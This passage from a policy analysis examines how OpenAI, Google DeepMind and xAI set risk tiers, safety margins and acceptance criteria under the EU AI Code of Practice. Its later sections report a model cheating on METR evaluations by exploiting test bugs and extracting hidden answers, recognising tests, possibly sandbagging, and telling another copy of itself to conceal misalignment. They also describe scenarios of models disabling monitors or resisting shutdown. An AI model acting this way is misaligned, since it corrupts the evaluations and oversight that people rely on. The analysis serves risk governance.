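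| xAI, cyber offence | No tiers defined; benchmarks for cyber ability, refusals and detection of malicious intent | Refusal training, filters, monitoring | No. xAI proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| xAI, loss of control | No tiers defined; behavioural tests, simulated deployments and monitoring | Oversight, training against deception and sycophancy, red-teaming | As above |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

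No tier in the table stops a release outright, because each company considers the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to doing so. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, but even this block lasts only until the safeguards are good enough.

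OpenAI's descriptions of its cyber tiers contain no numbers, and a reader cannot tell how many systems count as "many" or what makes a target "reasonably hardened". OpenAI does decide in advance which scores on its automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a new tier, but its governance framework does not include those scores. Whether the tiers are measurable in the Code's sense therefore depends largely on figures missing from the public text.

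Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" for each Critical Capability Level to give warning before a model reaches that level. When a model reaches the threshold, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches no capability level, so most decisions depend on where the company has set the levels. The lower, "tracked" levels are new in version 3.1 and cover CBRN risk and the misalignment category, but not cyber offence. The company can therefore accept a model just short of the critical cyber level without assessing its remaining risk, although it says it also applies safeguards earlier where appropriate.

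A model at a critical level needs adequate security for its weights. Google DeepMind can meet this condition by reaching the recommended security level or by judging its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies do for similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. That option is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1, which requires a provider to justify why the risk itself is acceptable, because large benefits do not make a risk smaller. The company evidently thinks benefits should affect how much risk to accept, since it describes its approach as "balancing safety with innovation".

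xAI has the least to show under Measure 4.1. Its commitment to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" matches OpenAI's wording exactly, as do the sentences around it. OpenAI goes on to define the tiers, whereas xAI mentions them once and sets out none in its sections on risk. Those sections also contain no numerical thresholds, although METR had singled out an earlier xAI policy for its heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. xAI's text moved closer to the Code's vocabulary and became harder to check.

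### From tier to decision at OpenAI

Of the three providers, OpenAI has published the most complete tiers, so its procedure is the easiest to follow from start to finish. Suppose it has trained a new model with strong hacking skills.

The governance framework covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. For OpenAI, these include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These figures help determine which risks OpenAI assesses. They do not limit how much risk it will accept, because they come without a probability, and an incident could exceed them whether its chance of happening was one in ten or one in a million.

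Before release, the company runs automated tests as proxies for the abilities in the tier descriptions. Some of these tests can rule a tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI therefore also considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and more expensive evaluations by third parties, before making a "holistic judgment".

OpenAI says it has, as a precaution, treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It gives this as an example and does not promise to do so every time. METR's template takes a similar approach to biological benchmarks.

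When OpenAI places a model in Tier 2, it chooses safeguards to suit the model's abilities and release plan, then assesses the remaining risk by the scale and probability of harm. If that risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further mitigations reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve continued development, internal use and release. It then documents its justification, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

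OpenAI's procedure is sensible except that it does not define "acceptable". In the worked example for cyber offence, the invented provider committed to no more than 0.01 additional attacks a year, a figure that the AI Office could dispute. OpenAI's public text contains no such figure, nor a category such as "unlikely but severe" that would serve the same purpose. Two careful teams could therefore follow the procedure with the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

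Under OpenAI's policy, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. For EU purposes, the provider is OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risk. The governance framework does not explain what happens if the Irish directors disagree with the leadership in the United States.

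OpenAI's best model, Astra, may already have reached the highest cyber tier in the company's governance framework. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated it as the company's first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explained that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. This description is very close to the wording of Tier 3 in the governance framework. If OpenAI treats the Critical threshold and Tier 3 as equivalent, Astra has reached Tier 3, and Measure 4.1 obliges the company to add a Tier 4.

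In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the critical cyber threshold. Revising that policy would not by itself add a tier to the governance framework, which summarises OpenAI's commitments under the Code.

The governance framework also covers little of what happens before release. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, whereas the Code's rule on proceeding also covers development. Under OpenAI's later practice, as described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. The company has also introduced safety cases and now trains its frontier models without live internet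 access.

### What the texts meet and what they leave unclear

OpenAI's framework includes several elements that the Code requires. Its tiers for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control are based on capabilities, and the company commits to justifying its findings in writing. It will assess the framework at least every 12 months and publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update.

In OpenAI's CBRN tiers, a model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help towards known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI compared its model with current tools instead, competitors' releases would make the model look less dangerous.

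Harmful manipulation is the clearest gap. OpenAI gives it a heading among the tiers but defines no tier for it, calls its approach exploratory, and estimates probability and severity only for the other three specified risks. It argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation risks better than testing before release. This argument has some merit because an influence operation depends on accounts, money and distribution as well as persuasive text, and laboratory tests capture little of that. But monitoring is a mitigation, and the Code does not exempt manipulation from tiers, so a provider still needs a criterion for deciding whether to release the model.

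Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation, which suggests that writing one is feasible. xAI names manipulation as one of its four main risk domains but describes how it addresses only the other three. Anthropic left manipulation off the list of risks when it announced its compliance framework.

None of the three companies in the table explains how it judges overall systemic risk. xAI promises a finding on overall risk but gives no method. OpenAI reviews the tiers category by category, and Google DeepMind has a separate acceptance rule for each type of capability level. This matters because the risks interact. xAI points out that many loss-of-control scenarios assume a model with offensive cyber abilities, which the model might use to copy itself to other servers or prevent a shutdown. A model in the middle tier for both risks could therefore be more dangerous than either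 tier suggests.

The forecasts that Measure 1.1 requires are missing too. OpenAI publishes no estimate of when its models will reach the next tier, and xAI has no published tiers to forecast. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds help it notice when a model is approaching a level, but they give outsiders no indication of when the model will reach it.

The Framework must also describe the mitigations for each tier. OpenAI lists its security measures in general terms, including encryption, access controls and staff screening, but does not match safeguards to tiers. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical capability level, but warns that it may determine specific mitigations only when a model reaches that level, because it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate. This is a fair reason to leave out details, but a less convincing one for omitting even a provisional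 list, which the provider could revise later.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each name only four main risk areas, though all three leave room for more. Google DeepMind says it continues to look for other domains of severe harm, and xAI says it may identify further risks for a particular model. None of the three gives a criterion for handling risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

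xAI's timetable also looks slack. It commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year. METR, working from the Code, wrote a six-month interval into its template for a company's most capable models, with exceptions such as an unchanged model or an imminent replacement.

### The public version and the AI Office's version

A gap in a public text does not prove a breach. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework, but under Measure 10.2 a provider has to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The provider may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. OpenAI's forecasts, its test scores for each tier and its method for overall risk could all be in the AI Office's copy.

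Companies have more reason to keep some of these items secret than others. Details of how a company protects its weights could help a thief, and a forecast of future capabilities could help a competitor. A method for combining four risk findings into one would help neither, so its absence from every public text is harder to justify. The summary does not mark what the company has removed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing item was redacted or was never in the full document.

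Changes can also be hard to notice. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that Google DeepMind released version 3.1 without a press release, although every earlier version had one. The company described the new tracked levels in an addition to its blog post from the previous September.

### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

The most detailed scoring so far gave the companies low marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, who worked at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, adapted 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on every criterion and gave supporting quotations, reasons and suggested improvements.

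Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

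The peer ceiling is probably more informative than the ranking. At least one company had already made each commitment behind the ceiling, so the others cannot easily call those commitments impractical. The gap is widest in governance, where a company can borrow from established industries, and narrowest in risk analysis, where even the best practices in the group reach only 39%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. For loss of control, companies often described research directions instead of mitigations. Phrases such as "may consider" left them free to decide later whether to pause development. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer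 was also zero. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

These scores do not measure compliance with the Code. The study's ideal framework states a maximum tolerable risk in terms of probability and severity. Measure 4.1 does not require this, so a provider could score badly on risk tolerance and still satisfy the measure. The researchers scored whether written commitments were present, which reveals little about their quality or about what a company does in practice. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. SaferAI also helped to write one of the frameworks.

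The other limitation is that both assessments are out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared company policies with Measure 4.1 in November 2025, using the versions then current: Anthropic's from May, OpenAI's from April, Google DeepMind's from September, Meta's from July and xAI's from August. It listed no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have published new texts since, so neither assessment covers the documents that now matter most for the Code.

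Some of the criticisms still apply to the newer texts. OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts, and its tiers still depend on undefined words such as "reasonably" and "meaningful". It has become more specific about governance for EU purposes and now names the company and the board responsible for compliance with the Code.

Californian law may discourage providers from being more precise. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor could more easily show that a company breached an exact threshold than that it failed to provide "appropriate" safeguards. Providers that use one public text for both California and the Code thus have a reason to keep it vague, even if they send the AI Office a more precise version.

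## Applying the criteria with a safety margin

After setting its tiers and testing its model, a provider must decide whether each systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to apply its criteria with a safety margin, an allowance for anything that could make the risk larger than it looks. The Code lists what the margin must cover but does not set its size, which can determine the decision for a model near a tier boundary.

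### From test results to an estimate of harm

Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each identified risk. The estimate must draw on the provider's risk scenarios, model evaluations and other evidence, including what it knows about serious incidents. The text, in the Future of Life Institute edition, allows several formats:

- A risk score is a single rating, such as "moderate" or "critical". It is quick to produce, but the provider can only add a margin by moving the rating up a whole step.
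- A risk matrix combines a probability with a severity, in words or in figures. A provider might write "0.5–2% a year" and "€1–10 billion of damage". The expected loss then lies anywhere between €5 million and €200 million a year, a fortyfold range.
- A probability distribution gives a chance for each level of harm, such as 90% for no additional attack in a year, 8% for one and 2% for two or more. The provider can then base its finding on the bad end of the distribution instead of the average, but this format needs the most data.

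Numerical scores are easier to compare and combine than verbal descriptions, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that they can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. The paper also notes a lack of specific guidance on presenting an estimate when one risk has many possible routes to harm.

A test score is not an estimate of harm, as the earlier example of three equally capable models showed. METR's template warns that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to real-world harm. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, adds that a model can trail the leaders on general tests and still be dangerous in a particular area.

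Ziosi and colleagues describe one way to estimate harm from test scores, which researchers have applied to nine models of cyber risk. The method breaks a scenario into steps and estimates how often attackers succeed at each step without AI. It then uses the scores to estimate how much the AI model would change those rates, and combines the steps.

Suppose criminals break into a company in 50% of attacks, spread through its network in 40% of those break-ins, and lock its files before anyone stops them in 10% of the cases where they spread. All three steps succeed in 2% of attacks. If the model doubles the last rate to 20%, the total rises to 4%. Errors in the rates also multiply, so if each true rate is a quarter higher than the provider's estimate, the true total is almost twice what the provider calculated.

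### Comparing the estimate with the criteria

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the next step is to compare these estimates with predefined risk acceptance criteria. Since tiers are based on capabilities, a provider needs something to connect them to the estimates, such as the limit of 0.01 additional attacks a year in the earlier worked example for cyber offence.

In this comparison, the provider usually asks which tier the model has reached, and then whether the risk that remains after that tier's safeguards is acceptable. Google DeepMind's framework follows this order. Its steps are to assess the inherent risk (the risk before safeguards), mitigate it, assess the residual risk, and then decide whether that risk is acceptable.

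The safety margin's allowance for untested abilities can move a model into a higher tier, and its allowance for possible safeguard failures can make the remaining risk unacceptable.

Measure 4.1 requires providers deciding whether a risk is acceptable to consider at least everything they learned in identifying and analysing it, including their estimate of it. A model just below a tier may therefore still need strong safeguards if its estimated harm is high.

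### What the margin must cover

The Code requires the safety margin to account for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessment and the mitigations.

Sources of risk include the model's abilities and tendencies, its access to tools, its number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders, all of which can change after the assessment. The provider may train the model further or let it use more computing power on each answer, and customers may connect it to better tools. A sensible allowance for these changes covers six months, because a provider must normally update the Model Report for its most capable models at least that often.

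The main limit of an assessment is under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out everything the model can do. According to Ziosi and colleagues, testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the results considerably.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires providers to minimise this problem. Their testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and must test it with the kind of tools it will have in use. The margin covers the uncertainty that remains. The Code also mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a provider that has underestimated its models before should use a larger margin.

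Mitigations can fail in three ways, according to the Code:

- Attackers can circumvent them, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's refusals.
- Someone can deactivate them, as a thief with a copy of the weights could do by retraining the model.
- The model itself can subvert them, for example by disabling the software that monitors it.

According to METR's template, filters and refusals are imperfect because many requests could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and because users can disguise harmful requests by rephrasing them. Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test its safeguards more thoroughly the more its finding depends on them, and to consider the probability that they will become less effective.

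The margin must also be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so it can differ among the four specified risks. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature and the evaluation of harmful manipulation as still at an early stage. That is a reason for a wider margin on manipulation, even if its harms are usually easier to reverse. Biological risk needs a wide margin because the harm could be enormous and impossible to undo.

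Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out safety margins when they apply their thresholds, but they do not say how many developers. Some companies have margins under another name. For example, OpenAI sometimes treats a model as past a threshold as a precaution, which amounts to a margin of unstated size.

METR's template includes a paragraph on margins that mostly repeats the Code's three headings. A provider that copied it would still have to decide how large each allowance should be, and Measure 7.2 requires the provider to give the AI Office details of the margins in its Model Report.

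### Three ways to express a margin

Suppose a tier begins when a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, and a new model solves 38. The provider could build in a margin by lowering the threshold, using a worst-case estimate, or using a confidence bound.

Lowering the trigger is the simplest method. The provider might apply the tier's safeguards from 35% instead of 50%, in which case the new model already needs them. The provider can set the trigger long before it has a model to sell, which makes the rule harder to weaken at release time. But the same trigger applies to every model, whether outside experts tested it for months or the provider tested it for a week. The provider therefore gains nothing from testing carefully, and some models get expensive safeguards they do not need.

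The trigger also has to be far enough below the tier to allow for progress between tests. METR's template includes lighter tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles. If each doubling adds about 10 points to the score, a trigger 15 points below the tier will probably catch the model in time, but with a trigger only 5 points below, the model could pass both the trigger and the tier between two tests.

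A worst-case estimate uses the most pessimistic plausible value for each uncertain quantity. In the earlier cyber example, the provider estimated that its Tier 2 model, with safeguards, would add 0.005 attacks a year. The model would add 0.12 attacks a year if there were four times as many criminal groups as the provider assumed, the model helped them twice as much, and the safeguards failed three times as often. This worst-case figure is 24 times the original estimate and 12 times the provider's limit.

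This method suits irreversible harms, such as an engineered pandemic. For most other risks it is too strict, because combining several pessimistic assumptions can rule out almost any capable model. Companies will then be tempted to call fewer values plausible, which undermines the method.

A confidence bound estimates how far a result could be off by chance. If the model solves 38 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 29% to 48%. The provider could use the upper end, 48%, and the model would still be below the tier. If the model solves 19 of 50 tasks, the score is also 38%, but the upper end rises to about 52%, which is past the tier's threshold. If it solves 152 of 400, the upper end falls to about 43%.

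Better testing narrows the margin, which gives the provider a reason to run more tasks. But the interval measures only chance variation. If the testers used poor tools, or the model deliberately did badly, running 400 tasks still produces a narrow interval around the wrong number.

A provider could reasonably combine these methods, using a confidence bound for chance variation and separate allowances for the other uncertainties. It should choose its method before it sees the score.

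### A model that scores 38%

Suppose the provider from the earlier cyber example trains a smaller model. Its Tier 2 begins when a model solves at least half of the eight-hour hacking tasks, and the new model solves 38%. The provider estimates the two allowances from its own record:

- On its last four models, outside testers with more time got scores 3, 5, 6 and 8 points higher than the provider had. It takes the largest gap, 8 points, as its allowance for under-elicitation.
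- After release, its last three models improved by 2, 4 and 7 points within six months. It is planning a large update, so it expects 7 points of improvement this time.

The total is 38 + 8 + 7 = 53%, so the provider counts the model as Tier 2. If it had used the average of each record instead, the allowances would have been 5.5 and about 4.3 points, for a total of about 48%, and the model would have stayed in Tier 1. An average corrects for the provider's usual errors but leaves no room for an unusually large one, so a safety margin has to be larger than the average.

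The table gives the adjusted score for allowances of different sizes. The model reaches Tier 2 at 50%.

| Allowance for under-elicitation | 3 points for improvement | 7 points for improvement | 11 points for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 45%, Tier 1 | 49%, Tier 1 | 53%, Tier 2 |
| 8 points | 49%, Tier 1 | 53%, Tier 2 | 57%, Tier 2 |
| 12 points | 53%, Tier 2 | 57%, Tier 2 | 61%, Tier 2 |

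Any combination of allowances that adds up to 12 points or more moves the model into Tier 2. The provider does not need to know each allowance exactly, only whether together they could plausibly reach 12. It should also check for double counting. Outside testers may have got higher scores because better tools had come out in the meantime, and the allowance for improvement may already cover those tools.

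If the provider counts the model as Tier 2, it next needs to know how often the safeguards fail. It earlier estimated that a Tier 2 model without safeguards would lead to 0.05 additional attacks a year, assuming 50 criminal groups, which is above the limit of 0.01. The number of groups was a guess, so the next table also includes the result for 100 groups.

| Share of groups that get past the safeguards | Additional attacks a year, 50 groups | Additional attacks a year, 100 groups |
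|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025, acceptable | 0.005, acceptable |
| 10% | 0.005, acceptable | 0.01, just acceptable |
| 20% | 0.01, just acceptable | 0.02, unacceptable |
| 30% | 0.015, unacceptable | 0.03, unacceptable |

If the safeguards failed against 10% of the simulated groups in testing, the failure rate could double without exceeding the limit, but only if the provider was right about the number of groups. If there are 100 groups, a 10% failure rate already reaches the limit.

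It also matters whether the failure rate is measured per request or per group. A filter that misses 2% of harmful requests can be worse than one that fails against 10% of groups. If a group sends 50 requests, each with an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. The failures may also not be independent. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak that works every time, the failure rate for every group could approach 100%. For this reason, METR's template requires developers of models in its chemical and biological tier to verify that thousands of hours of expert attacks do not produce a universal jailbreak.

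The two tables also show a flaw in using tiers alone. In this example, moving from 49% to 50% raises the estimated harm without safeguards tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05 attacks a year, although a one-point difference in ability can hardly matter that much. A provider whose model is at 49% should therefore estimate that model's harm directly instead of using the Tier 1 figure.

The allowances are also useful after release. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to list foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification would no longer hold. Here, those could include an update that raises the score by more than the 7 points allowed for, or a published jailbreak that defeats the filters.

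### How large the uncertainty is in practice

Recent tests suggest that the uncertainty about advanced models can be much larger than allowances of 8 and 7 points. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks to measure its 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.

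The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same setup, and its estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
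|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. According to Transformer, the 11.3-hour figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

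A provider could not base an acceptance finding on these figures alone. The November 2025 revision of METR's template includes a loss-of-control tier for models that succeed half the time on machine-learning projects that take an expert at least 40 hours. METR did not apply that tier to GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR's coding tasks differ from machine-learning projects. But if a provider applied a 40-hour limit to tasks like METR's, the model would be far below the limit using the 11.3-hour figure and well above it using the 71-hour figure.

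A confidence bound would not have solved the problem. The upper end of the interval for the standard method is 40 hours, well below the 71 hours METR estimated by discarding the cheating attempts. The interval describes the uncertainty that remains after the evaluator has chosen a scoring rule, and here the choice of rule affected the estimate more than chance did.

None of the three rules is clearly right for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Counting cheating as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. For cyber offence, finding and exploiting a weakness in the test environment is arguably direct evidence of the ability being measured, so a provider could justify counting some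 of these attempts there even if it discards them when measuring ordinary programming.

METR resolved the question using further benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend. This evidence led METR to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. The conclusion is reasonable, but it partly relies on the company's own data and on the assumption that progress will follow its usual path. A safety margin is supposed to allow for cases in which that assumption fails.

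The uncertainty was already considerable when cheating was less of a problem. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a point estimate of 162 minutes and a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper end was about 2.2 times the point estimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end was about 3.5 times the point estimate under the standard method and about 160 times when METR discarded the cheating attempts. Two evaluations do not prove a trend, but longer tasks are harder to build, so a few of them can greatly affect the results for the strongest models.

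### Models that recognise tests

METR also observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would in normal use, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability (sandbagging). The Code's glossary counts sandbagging as deception, and Appendix 3.2 requires providers to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations.

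METR did not find that the model had hidden its abilities, but its tests focused more on what the model could do than on its intentions, so they provide little evidence either way. However, METR noted that the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse tendencies. But it warned that if future models showed much less of this behaviour, they might have learned to evade detection. In that case, a provider might need a wider safety margin despite better test results. METR added that traditional testing before release cannot settle whether a model is evading detection, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

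The allowance for sandbagging is hard to quantify. A provider could disguise half its tests as ordinary work and compare the scores. If the model solved 38% of the obvious tests and 44% of the disguised ones, the provider would have a reason to set the allowance at 6 points or more. But a model that recognized the disguised tests would show no gap, so the provider could not drop the allowance just because the scores matched. Training the model to perform its best on the test tasks, which the Code suggests as an elicitation technique, may reveal more because it does not depend on the disguise working.

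### When a provider finds no outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators, in addition to the provider's own team, to test the model, unless the provider can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already treated as safe. A provider that fails to appoint a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one if it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then take the additional uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

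The 8-point allowance in the example was based on the record of outside testers. A provider without such testers has less reason to trust its own score, so it should allow more. Suppose it expects only 3 points of improvement. With 8 points for under-elicitation, the total is 49% and the model stays in Tier 1. If the provider adds 2 points for the lack of outside testing, the total is 51% and the model moves into Tier 2.

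The rule is sensible, but its weakness is that the provider decides how much uncertainty the missing evaluator adds. A company that dislikes outside scrutiny might prefer to add two points rather than appoint an evaluator, especially if its model is so far from a tier that the extra points change nothing. The search requirement limits this, as does the duty under Measure 7.4 to justify the absence of an evaluator in the Model Report. If a provider were repeatedly unable to appoint anyone, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt that the provider was trying.

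An outside evaluator does not remove the uncertainty either. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. Many testers get less access than this, yet METR still could not produce a robust figure. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

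### Overall systemic risk

A model can pass on every individual risk and still be too dangerous overall. Suppose a provider estimates that each of the four specified risks has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and accepts up to 1% for each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If the provider accepts no more than 3% a year overall, the model is not acceptable.

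If the individual estimates already account for links between the risks, that figure cannot exceed 4%, the sum of the four. But the links can make the disasters worse, because one can trigger another. If the four risks are independent, two or more disasters happen in about 0.06% of years. If a loss of control led to a major cyberattack half the time, those two would happen together in about 0.5% of years, more than eight times as often. Appendix 1.2 of the Code lists the potential to trigger other systemic risks as a characteristic of systemic risk.

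Measure 4.1 does not prescribe how to reach the finding on overall risk, and none of the published frameworks compared earlier explains its method for doing so. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that this part of risk management is underdeveloped for advanced AI, because developers mostly judge risks individually and either leave their combination implicit or omit it.

Established industries combine risks by adding them together, with extra weight for the most relevant ones, or by modelling how they affect each other. It is unclear how well these methods transfer to AI, because the harms include economic damage, deaths, loss of trust and violations of rights, and companies can measure some much better than others. For example, adding a 1% chance of a billion-euro cyberattack to a 1% chance of widespread political manipulation gives 2%, but it is hard to say what the 2% refers to.

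Ziosi and colleagues also ask whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The Code largely settles this for signatories, because Measure 4.1 requires them to determine whether each identified risk is acceptable and lets them proceed only if the risks are acceptable. This rules out the method, used in some industries, of accepting a higher risk in one area if risks elsewhere fall by at least as much. A provider could not, for example, offset an unacceptable cyber risk with excellent biological safeguards.

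The harder case is the one in which every risk passes but the total may not. METR's template points to three possible approaches:

- One framework sets overall limits on outcomes, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This captures damage from both cyber offence and loss of control, although 10% a year seems a very high limit for a single model.
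- A method adapted from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants, lists severe outcomes to avoid, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.
- The US standards agency NIST suggests combining impact and likelihood, for example by multiplying them. But a 1% chance of €100 billion in damage and a 50% chance of €2 billion both come to €1 billion, and a society might reasonably find the first much less acceptable.

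Providers with numerical estimates could more simply start with the overall limit and divide it among the risks. If the limit is 3% a year, the provider could allow 0.75% for each of the four risks. A model that passes on all four then has a total risk of no more than 3%, whether or not the risks are independent. That would give the provider a clear justification under point (3) of Measure 4.1.

This approach also has drawbacks. An equal split is arbitrary, and the estimate for manipulation may be little more than a guess. Dividing the limit also gives the provider a reason not to identify further risks, because a fifth risk would shrink each share to 0.6%. A provider could avoid this by reserving part of the limit for risks it has not yet identified. A provider that uses ratings instead of numbers cannot divide the limit, but it could still decide in advance that two or more risks close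 to their limits make the overall risk unacceptable.

The safety margin complicates the total because Measure 4.1 applies the margin to each risk and does not describe a separate one for the overall finding. Suppose each of four risks has an estimate of 1% and a worst-case figure of 3%. Combining the four worst-case figures gives about 11.5%, which is too pessimistic if the errors are independent, because all four estimates are unlikely to be so far off at once.

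The errors may well be related, though. If the same team used the same weak tools for every test, or if the model recognised all the tests and held back, every estimate would be too low. In that case 11.5% may be closer to the truth than 3.9%. A provider that has seen signs of test recognition should therefore use the worst-case figures for its overall finding.

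## Judging a model by comparison with other models

Appendix 2 of the Code lightens a provider's duties for a model that is no riskier than one the provider already treats as safe. Some companies' own policies also include marginal-risk clauses, which let the company relax its safeguards when other available models already pose the same risk.

### What makes a model a safe reference

The Code calls the model on the safe side of the comparison a "safe reference model". The provider chooses it separately for each systemic risk, so it could use one model for cyber offence and another for harmful manipulation. According to the Future of Life Institute edition, the reference must meet three conditions:

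- **History.** Either the model was already on the market when the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with a finding that its risks are acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- **Visibility.** The provider knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models, and for any other model if the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
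- **No contrary evidence.** The provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The history condition lets older models serve as references even though nobody had to find their risks acceptable under the Code. It covers even o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the chairs' examples of the most advanced models. This was practical, because without older models providers would have had no references on the Code's first day, and even a minor variant of an existing model would have needed full treatment. Providers also had some experience of how people used these models. But a year without a disaster is weak evidence about a risk like an engineered pandemic, which might be very unlikely in any one year and still be unacceptable.

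The exemption matters less as models improve, because a new flagship model will be far more capable than any model from mid-2025. A small, cheap model, however, may well be similar to a model from that time.

The visibility condition largely limits providers to comparisons with their own models and open-weight models, because they don't normally have the weights of a rival's closed model. Recent open-weight models from companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta and DeepSeek, will usually fail the history condition because the models have not gone through the Code's process.

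### The tests for the new model

Under Appendix 2.2, a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it passes a scenario test, a benchmark test and a differences test.

For the scenario test, the provider first identifies the model's risks in the usual way. The model passes if the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen than with the reference model.

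For the benchmark test, the new model's scores must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider uses lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art and cover both general abilities and those specific to the risk. It may disregard a minor increase in ability that does not materially increase the risk.

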